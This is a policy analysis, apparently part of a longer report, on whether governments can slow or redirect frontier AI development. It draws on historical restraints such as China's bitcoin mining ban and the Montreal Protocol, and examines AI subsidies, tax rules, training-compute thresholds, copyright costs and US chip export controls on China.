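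Frontier AI depends far less on public grants than stem-cell research did, so withdrawing them would have little effect. A tax or an expensive legal duty would be closer to the stem-cell policy, because it would make research more expensive but leave it legal. If AI developers responded as the stem-cell scientists did, the policy would have a large effect at first, but the richest laboratories would adapt within a few years and end up with a larger share of the field. A government that judged the policy on its first two years would therefore greatly overestimate its effectiveness.

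### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's campaign against bitcoin mining is a closer match in one respect, because it restricted computing. Miners keep the currency's records. Their machines compete around the world to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks several provinces ordered miners to shut down.

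The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at Cambridge University, uses the internet addresses of miners in several large mining groups to estimate each country's share of the world's mining computation.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

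The world's total Bitcoin mining power fell by 38% in June 2021, so many machines did stop. It had recovered to about its old level by around the end of the year. Chinese owners shipped machines to Kazakhstan and the United States, and companies elsewhere bought new ones.

China's own share was back to 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that so much mining could have restarted in a month. They think many miners had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. The zero for August is therefore too low, by an unknown amount. In November 2025, four years after the ban, Reuters reported an industry estimate that China had about 14% of the world total. The ban caused a large and lasting drop in mining in China, but it reduced worldwide mining for only about six months.

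Bitcoin's design made a rebound especially likely. The network pays out a nearly fixed number of coins each day, however many machines compete for them. When 38% of the computing disappeared, each remaining machine would earn about 61% more coins on average, so miners elsewhere had an immediate reason to expand. AI companies get no such automatic gain, but they do compete for many of the same customers, and a ban in one country would leave more of the market to companies in others.

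Cryptocurrency mining is much easier to move than frontier AI research. Each machine works on its own, needs almost no staff and can run in a shed with a good power supply. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips and a skilled team, so it should be harder to relocate and to hide. Other governments also had nothing to fear from a mining ban. A country whose ban pushed frontier AI research abroad might strengthen a rival, which would make its government less willing to keep the ban.

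### Restraints that lasted

Some restraints have held for decades. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because sonic booms disturbed people, and the ban lasted more than fifty years before President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, could still fly over the ocean, but only 14 entered airline service, and no company has put a successor into service since they stopped flying in 2003. High fuel costs also hurt Concorde, so the ban was not the only cause.

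No country openly permits people to have children from embryos with edited genes, a practice called heritable or germline editing. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with policies on the subject prohibited it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. This restraint may be weakening. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, disclosed that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

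The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has ended nearly all production of the ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a manufacturer gains little by moving to one. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported a rise in emissions of one banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities acted.

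All three rules restricted the use or production of something outsiders could detect, through a sonic boom, the birth of a child or traces in the atmosphere. People also gave up fairly little, and no country expected to lose a war or an industry by complying. Travellers still had ordinary jets, most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could screen their embryos, and chemical companies developed substitutes.

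The first two also held back development mainly by removing the market. An aircraft company has little reason to design a supersonic airliner that cannot fly from New York to Los Angeles, and investors have little reason to fund a treatment that no clinic may offer. This is the market-size effect again, but here it favours restraint. A policy that moved AI from training to deployment would lose that advantage, because the market for research results would keep growing while the policy limited the research. None of these three cases tested that kind of restraint.

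### The dispute over technological inevitability

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argues that people hold back valuable technologies more often than they notice. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering to cool the planet, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She also cites vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators prohibited human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, after an early trial seemed to have harmed children. AI Impacts has since collected more cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations".

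Grace questions what people count as an incentive, since a technology that might kill its makers is not obviously in their interest, even if it would make them rich for a few years. She also thinks that people who call restraint impossible have often not tried to work out what it would take. Her list shows that large benefits do not guarantee that somebody will develop a technology promptly, but it cannot be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds because it is a list of successes.

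Mechanize takes the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded the company to automate all work. It sells training tasks to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The essay argues that physics and earlier inventions largely determine the order in which people discover technologies. Inventors often reach the same result independently at nearly the same time. Societies with no contact, such as those of Europe and the Americas before 1492, separately developed farming, cities and writing. Mechanize argues that when a technology offers large and quick economic or military gains, somebody will build it, and a country that refuses will fall behind.

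Both sides can account for most of the cases in this section. Supersonic flight and embryo editing offered limited gains, so Mechanize can accept that restraint worked there. Nuclear power is harder for Mechanize to explain. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors, while France came to generate about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States had the skill, the money and a military interest in the technology, yet it held back a large industry for decades. Mechanize could answer that coal and gas were nearly as cheap, so the United States gave up little, and that the technology went ahead in France anyway. AI is already bringing in revenue faster than any of Grace's examples did, which supports Mechanize, at least on whether a country could maintain restraint alone.

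Much of the disagreement is about what restraint is meant to achieve. Mechanize mainly argues that nobody can prevent a technology permanently. Someone who wants a few more years for safety research doesn't need to dispute this, and the streptococcus rule delayed human trials by more than two decades. Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence about when an invention will come than about whether it will. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France separately found the modern way to make aluminium, so stopping either man would have changed little. But the process needed large amounts of electricity, which had only recently become affordable, and it would have been little use without it.

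## AI subsidies, tax rules and legal thresholds in force

Few AI policies in force target how compute is divided between research and serving customers. Most make computing cheaper for any purpose, while a few legal duties apply to training.

| Policy | Main terms | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model vouchers | Half or more of the cost of using another company's model | Deployment |
| Chinese compute vouchers | Usually 30% to 60% of chip rent | Both, or research, depending on the city |
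| EU gigafactories | Up to €10bn of public money | Both, reportedly half each |
| US write-offs | Immediate tax deductions for equipment and domestic research | Both |
| US research credit | About 9% of eligible costs at a fast-growing company | Research |
| State exemptions for data centres | No sales tax on servers | Both |
| Training-compute thresholds | Safety and reporting duties above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Deployment, slightly |
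| Copyright | Damages and licence fees for training data | Deployment, slightly |

### Vouchers for chips and for models

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through the economy. According to CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), the plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also calls for more data, computing power and research talent, so it promotes deployment without calling for less AI training.

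Local governments subsidise firms' AI bills through vouchers. E-Town, a development zone in Beijing that covers 225 square kilometres, provides compute subsidies of 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), which Qian and colleagues mistakenly attribute to the municipal government. Under the zone's guide for applicants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), a company can reclaim up to 30% of its chip rent, whether it trains models or runs them. Each company can reclaim at most 20 million yuan a year, so five companies could use up the whole budget.

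E-Town offers another 100 million yuan a year in model vouchers, solely for using models. The voucher pays half the cost of a model service, up to 5 million yuan, according to the zone's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). It excludes hardware and wages, and the customer can't resell the service or have ownership ties to the supplier. In July 2026 the zone opened a platform that deducts up to 65% from the price at purchase, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). Of the Chinese schemes, the voucher is the closest to the inference subsidy in the worked model.

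Shanghai allotted more money to computing power than to model use. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, 300 million for model vouchers and 100 million for buying data. The compute voucher normally covers up to 30% of the rent for computing power, but under the full text of the measures, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), some small, young companies can reclaim the entire rent for up to a year.

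Shenzhen's voucher favours research. In 2024 it also paid for model services that companies used in applications, with a yearly limit of 3 million yuan, according to the guide from the city's science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2024). The 2026 voucher covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and pays for inference only to check the results of training. The bureau's 2026 guide sets the rate at up to 50%, or 60% for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan. The city has since created a separate voucher for model use, so the change doesn't show that it stopped supporting deployment. Beijing's city-wide voucher also favours research. Its guide, *算力券政策申报说明*, lists work on AI agents and on models that simulate the physical world among the eligible projects.

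These vouchers are too small to affect frontier development much. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $200,000 rents 80,000 hours on an advanced chip, while a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. Shanghai's vouchers total less than 1% of the Chinese technology company Alibaba's planned average annual spending on AI and cloud infrastructure, as of 2025. Vouchers matter more to a small company that wants to adapt an existing model or pay for inference.

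The records Shanghai requires for its compute vouchers may be more useful to other governments than its subsidy rates. The city economy commission's notice requires applicants to list each job run on the rented chips, with the model size, number of chips, and start and finish times to the second, and to provide machine logs for spot checks (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). A regulator could use similar records to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. But applicants name the jobs themselves, and a frontier developer under a spending cap would have much more reason to mislabel one than a voucher applicant does.

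No published evaluation compares companies that received vouchers with similar companies that did not, so it is unclear how much of the subsidised use would have happened anyway, or who kept the money. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that when each unit of model use is subsidised, the developer can offset the customer's gain by changing its fee or making the model less adaptable.

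Other governments also mix the two goals. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directed about €1 billion from existing programmes to adoption in industries such as health care and manufacturing. India's government approved a national AI programme in 2024 with a budget of 104 billion rupees over five years. The programme rents chips to start-ups and researchers for less than a dollar an hour. They can use the chips to serve customers, but the programme also sponsors new Indian models.

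### Public supercomputers and Europe's gigafactories

Publicly owned computers have mostly served research. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists JUPITER, in Germany, among the ten most powerful in the world and gives 2027 as the expected date for another large system, Alice Recoque. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A developer with sole use of it could perform 10^25 training operations in about 12 days, but many scientific projects share it.

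The European Union wants up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories", which companies would build and run with public support. It announced the plan in February 2025 and asked for bids in July 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU and 18 member states would spend up to €10 billion on computing time from the winning bidders, and private investors would contribute at least €20 billion.

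| | First phase, EU money per site | Second phase, EU money per site | Total EU money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four medium-sized sites | €100m | €400m | €2bn |
| Up to three large sites | €200m | €800m | €3bn |

Member states would match these amounts, bringing the total to €10 billion. But the first phase includes only €1 billion of EU money, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives about the same figure for the funds actually committed. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* notes that the rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which politicians have yet to agree on.

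Fakti also reports that the technical requirements divide each site's computing equally between training and use, while industry experts put actual demand at about 30% training and 70% use. If this second-hand account of the tender is right, the EU has come unusually close to setting a ratio between the two, and the ratio gives training more than its share of demand. At a site with 50,000 chips, the rule would reserve 25,000 for training, but by the experts' estimate customers would want only 15,000. The operator would have to cut prices to fill the other 10,000 or leave them idle. Industry experts told Reporter, the news portal that Fakti cites, that very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models.

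Bidders have been slow to commit to the EU's AI gigafactories. The plan drew 77 expressions of interest, but the Commission moved the deadline for large sites from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives the new deadline as 30 December. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, instead attributed the extension to member states' requests for time to arrange finance and contracts. Bidders for medium-sized sites have until February 2027. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics.

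Winning bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories would have up to 18 months after signing a contract in 2027 to begin operating, so there is no evidence yet of the sites' effect on research or adoption. Their planned size also suggests a limited effect on the frontier. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that a large site would eventually need at least four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful public AI facility has now. That would be enough for a serious training run, but many users would share the chips.

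### American tax deductions

The US tax law of July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, provided they acquired it after 19 January 2025. Earlier law would have allowed an immediate deduction of 40% in 2025 and none from 2027.

Deducting the full cost of servers immediately lets a company take the deduction sooner but doesn't increase the total. Under the ordinary schedule, the company deducts $100 of servers over six tax years. At an 8% interest rate, those deductions are worth as much as an immediate deduction of about $87.60. Deducting the full $100 immediately adds the remaining $12.40, which saves about $2.60 in present value at the 21% corporate tax rate. The saving is the same whether the servers train models or answer customers' questions.

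The second change in the 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of domestic research, including software development, immediately. From 2022 to 2024, they had to spread those deductions over five years, so a company could immediately deduct the rent on chips for serving customers but not the rent on chips for developing a model. The change saves about $3.60 for each $100 of research, calculated by the same method. This favours research compared with the previous three years, but only by ending its less favourable treatment. Companies must still spread deductions for research abroad over 15 years, which gives American companies a reason to keep research at home.

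An older policy, the federal research tax credit, does more to favour research. Under the simpler of its two formulas, a company receives 14% of eligible research spending above half its average for the previous three years. If spending doubles every year, the credit comes to about 12% of the current year's spending, or 9% after accounting for its effect on other deductions. If the credit covered all research compute, training's share of chips in the worked model would rise from 43% to 45%.

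In practice the credit excludes the cost of chips that a company owns. Rented computing can qualify, but it is less clear whether a large cluster that one developer rents for itself does. A company without taxable profit also has to carry the credit forward to later years, along with much of the benefit of immediate deductions.

No study has isolated the 2025 law's effect on AI investment. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) found that earlier versions of the equipment write-off raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10% in 2001–04 and 17% in 2008–10, with small firms responding nearly twice as strongly as large ones. The largest buyers of AI chips had more cash than most of those firms and faced a shortage of chips, so the response in AI was probably smaller, at least at first.

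### State exemptions and federal help for data centres

More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, has generally required an investment of at least $150 million and 50 new jobs. In Northern Virginia the tax is 6%, so the exemption saves $60 million on $1 billion of servers, more than twice what the immediate federal write-off saves.

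Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in the year to June 2023, according to the state's legislative auditors. In an earlier review, they estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using it would not have come to Virginia otherwise. That is a large effect on where companies build, but the estimate doesn't show how the exemption affects the total amount they build nationwide. Wilson's study of state research credits suggests that much of Virginia's gain may have come from other states. The exemption also applies to any kind of computing, including ordinary websites and data storage.

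The federal government has helped mainly by making construction easier. In *The Big AI State*, Chen describes orders that exempt more data centres from environmental reviews, open federal land to developers and offer financial assistance. He argues that private investors were already willing to supply plenty of money, so these measures mainly make their returns more certain. The measures can still increase the supply of computing if permits or electricity are the bottleneck. In the worked model, that would move the market towards the case where chips are plentiful and both research and deployment grow.

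### How training-compute thresholds work

To find out whether a model crosses a legal threshold, a developer has to add up the operations used to train it. Pretraining a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 100 billion × 16 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^24, operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

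Suppose the developer then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a trillion tokens and learns from them. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per weight per token, and learning from them takes another six. The two steps add 8 × 10^23 operations, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25 and puts the model above the threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
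|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500m for the full duties | $500m |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report incidents | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
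| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |

A developer that passes the European threshold, or can foresee that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model doesn't pose the serious risks that the law presumes for models of that size. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. In New York, they have 72 hours. None of the three laws requires government approval before a model is released, so they avoid the long wait that drove companies away from some cancer research.

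The European and Californian laws count computing used for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and the European law also counts computing used to generate synthetic data. But both count only the computing that goes into a particular model, so they leave out most of the experiments that precede a large run and any computing a finished model uses to reason for longer. Since experiments and unreleased models took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, a threshold is a poor measure of how much research a company does.

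### Compliance costs and the size of models

By a rough estimate, compliance costs may give developers more reason to stay below the European threshold of 10^25 operations than the American one of 10^26. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 runs at 40% of its top speed and costs $2.50 an hour, a run costs about $18 million at the European threshold and $180 million at the American one. If compliance takes 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each, the extra $10 million would add more than half to the cost of a run near the European threshold, but only about 6% near the American one.

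For a leading developer, the cost is tiny. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and employing these specialists for half a year would cost less than 0.1% of that. The company had also published a safety policy before any of the laws required one, so part of the cost wasn't new. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum is much larger, about $137 million based on the company's 2025 revenue.

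The duties also don't grow with the size of the training run. A developer that has already trained a model with 10^26 operations would cross no new threshold by training one with 10^27. A threshold can discourage a smaller company from crossing it, but it does little to slow companies that are already far above it. Kumar and Manning projected that between 103 and 306 models would pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which suggests that the European threshold will increasingly apply to models well behind the frontier.

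There is no public evidence that a developer kept a model below a threshold to avoid these duties. If many did, models would cluster just under the threshold, with unusually few just above it. That pattern would be hard to detect, because developers now rarely publish their training compute and outside estimates are too rough to tell 9 × 10^24 operations from 1.1 × 10^25. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and trained it with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the six-operations rule. That is well below the European threshold, but the reason may be that DeepSeek had limited access to chips and designed the model to save computing.

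Training compute can also fall from one model to the next for commercial reasons, as it did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5 sooner, and reinforcement learning let it improve on GPT-4.5 without a larger base model. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to serve, and OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for it, compared with $10 for GPT-5 at launch. Both models probably exceeded the European threshold, and GPT-5 came out before either California or New York had enacted its law. Someone comparing only these two models could mistake the fall for a regulatory success, even though OpenAI's total research spending was rising.

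The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer could also train a model of any size and avoid them by not selling it there. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release some of its Llama models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its dispute was largely about personal data rather than the compute threshold, but withholding models in response to a threshold would reduce deployment and leave research unchanged.

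### Copyright as a cost of training

Copyright law can make training more expensive because developers copy large amounts of text, pictures and music. In June 2025 an American judge ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, the largest known copyright payment by an AI developer.

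The settlement equals about a fifth of Anthropic's compute costs in 2025, but it penalised how the company had obtained the books. Buying and scanning 500,000 books would have cost $25 million, even at $50 each. The settlement also covered past conduct, so it didn't raise the cost of further training, whereas a tax on research compute would.

Licences are a continuing cost. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, though a developer may need many such agreements. A licence costs about the same whether a developer trains one model on the material or ten, so the burden is greatest for small companies.

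American courts have not settled how far fair use protects training on copyrighted works. In June 2025, one judge ruled for Meta but warned that such training could often be illegal if the resulting models flooded the market for the original works. If higher courts adopt that view, developers could face much larger bills.

Other places have written copyright exceptions into law. Since 2019 Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The EU allows commercial data mining unless the owner has opted out. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. These differences give developers some reason to train in one place rather than another.

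There is little evidence that developers have moved training abroad to avoid copyright restrictions. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over an image generator. In 2025 Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Training abroad can thus put a developer beyond the reach of a national copyright law, but Stability had rented computing from Amazon and could have chosen the location for price or availability. Japan's permissive copyright rule has not attracted the leading American developers' main training runs, which suggests that chips, electricity and staff matter more.

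Copyright seems to reduce data mining by academics. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021), in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, found that data mining made up a smaller share of research in countries where scholars needed the copyright owner's permission. Frontier developers, which have more money for licences and lawyers, can more easily pay for data or train their models in another country.

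The EU has tried to limit developers' ability to avoid its copyright rules by training models elsewhere. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for following EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble extends that expectation to models trained outside the EU. Copyright law can also create liability for deployment as well as training. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce for users.

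### Whether American policy favours training

The financial measures only partly support Omaar's March 2025 claim, made for the Center for Data Innovation, that American policy favours training over inference. The research credit favours research, but the equipment write-off, state exemptions and faster permits help any company that installs servers, whether they are used for training or inference. Compute thresholds and copyright claims fall mostly on training, though they cost leading developers little.

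Her complaint that energy policy favours training is weak for the same reason, since a new power station can supply inference just as easily. She also wants standards that show buyers how much energy each model uses, so that developers compete to make models cheaper to run. These standards would favour inference more directly than extra electricity would, but they would not limit research.

Her argument that Washington neglected data centres abroad is weaker now than when she made it. Chen describes a later federal effort to underwrite exports of American chips, models and data-centre equipment together, which addresses part of her complaint. Her claim that export controls concentrated on training chips depends on which chips Washington restricted and how Chinese companies used the chips it did not restrict.

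## Chip export controls as a test

American controls on chips for China are the largest attempt so far to limit another country's frontier development. The official reasons are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technology consultant Paul Triolo, cited in Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026), describes the goal as slowing China's ability to develop AI.

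Chip export controls give some evidence on how much a shortage of compute delays stronger models. They are less useful as evidence on whether policy can move investment from training to deployment, although for more than a year the United States let China buy a chip suited to inference while banning the chips best suited to training.

### Why the design of a chip matters

Training needs fast processing and fast links between chips. Generating answers depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for every token and does little arithmetic with them.

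| Nvidia chip | Processing speed (H100 = 100) | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800, made for China | 100 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20, made for China | 15 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 100 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | 227 | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

An H20 can read all the weights of a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 writes an answer for a single user about a fifth faster. This advantage shrinks when a service handles many users together, because the chip then does more arithmetic with each weight it reads. A training run that takes 30 days on a cluster of H100s would take about 200 days on the same number of H20s.

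Reinforcement learning blurs this division, because an H20 generates training rollouts as well as it generates answers for customers. Selling China an inference chip therefore also helped Chinese research.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast links. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the H800, which kept the H100's full processing speed. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Bureau replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area. The new rule stopped sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with it.

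In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, because of its memory bandwidth and link speed. By then, models that reasoned at length had made inference far more valuable. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials were already discouraging companies from buying the chip.

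President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It applies to chips below a set processing performance and with less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users, and an independent laboratory must test the chips before export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the decision as a move from strict exclusion to managed access.

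The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing speed but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so this decision relaxed the limit on training far more than on inference. It has had little impact so far because China has effectively blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented advanced chips in other countries. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this perfectly legal and reported that Chinese customers had reserved capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. The Bureau now holds that one of its 2023 rules already restricted some of these arrangements, according to Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026).

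A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit measures peak speed adjusted for numerical precision. Sheppard calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the threshold. A cluster of 758 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the threshold is far below what a frontier training run requires. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain licences.

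The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. But the threshold is based on capacity, regardless of how the customer uses it. The main exemption by use is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* explains that this exemption excludes any system that can generate new content. The rule therefore exempts an older kind of inference but restricts chatbots along with training.

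The exemption creates the same relabelling problem that a research tax would face. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. ByteDance owns TikTok, and it both recommends videos and trains models. The Bureau will have to decide which of that work qualifies and find a way to check.

### How much compute China has

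Estimates of China's compute vary widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had imported, made, smuggled or rented abroad, and put the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk's companion estimate worked backwards from the models that China trains and runs, and produced the same figure. This agreement gives only limited support to the figure, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

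The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. ChinaTalk converts chips into H100s by processing speed alone, which counts an H20 as about 15% of an H100. But an H20 can generate some answers faster than an H100, so such totals understate China's inference capacity.

ChinaTalk now estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's total compute, after estimating more than a third in April. The Institute for Progress estimates nearly a quarter, and the advisory firm Hutong Research, cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, estimates about 30%. The share is higher for frontier training because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models,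 or about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The new rule may affect the growth of China's compute more than its existing capacity. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented compute to rise from about 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase would have been more than 40% of the total growth it predicted for China.

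### Delay in compute and delay in capability

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of frontier compute than they would have without it. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028.

The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop, which accounts for about half of the spread in the results. This depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences the government grants and how much leaks. If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, the government licenses a fifth of that, and 30% of the rest continues through intermediaries, the rule would stop 53% of rented compute and cause a delay of about six months. If the government licensed half and half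 of the rest leaked, the rule would stop 24% and the delay would be under three months. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, and its model leaves out new limits on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers.

A country can be further behind in computing power than in AI capability. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, but the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If American computing power has quadrupled each year, as Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's did, the United States had China's present amount about two years ago.

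*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the Institute for Progress's explanation. A 16-fold gap in training compute would by itself give American developers a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. At the same ratios, a six-month delay in compute would delay Chinese models by less than two months, or by a little over three if American companies prevented distillation completely. These estimates are rough because the ratio for the whole gap may not hold for a small change in it.

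Distillation helps much less with deployment, because a company that cheaply copies a strong model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers. The rule could therefore hold back the use of AI in China more than the quality of Chinese models, which is the opposite of what supporters of a shift towards deployment want.

### How Chinese developers responded

Most reports of the November rule's effects are still warnings. Tencent expects its next Hunyuan model to take longer, and Alibaba may reduce its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the developer Zhipu has delayed releases and gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. That estimate also reflects stronger American defences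 against distillation, so it doesn't measure the effect of the chip rule alone.

The largest companies can cope best with the export controls. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips, and they have other businesses to pay for research. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small developers are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. As with the limits on stem-cell funding, the controls may leave the richest organisations with a larger share of the field.

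Chinese companies are also buying more chips at home. Huawei supplied a fifth of China's AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, and the bank UBS expects the combined share of all Chinese chipmakers to rise from 40% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2028. But the domestic share can also rise just because imports fall. If a country buys 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, and the foreign ones fall to five, the domestic share rises to 89% even though the country buys no more domestic chips than before.

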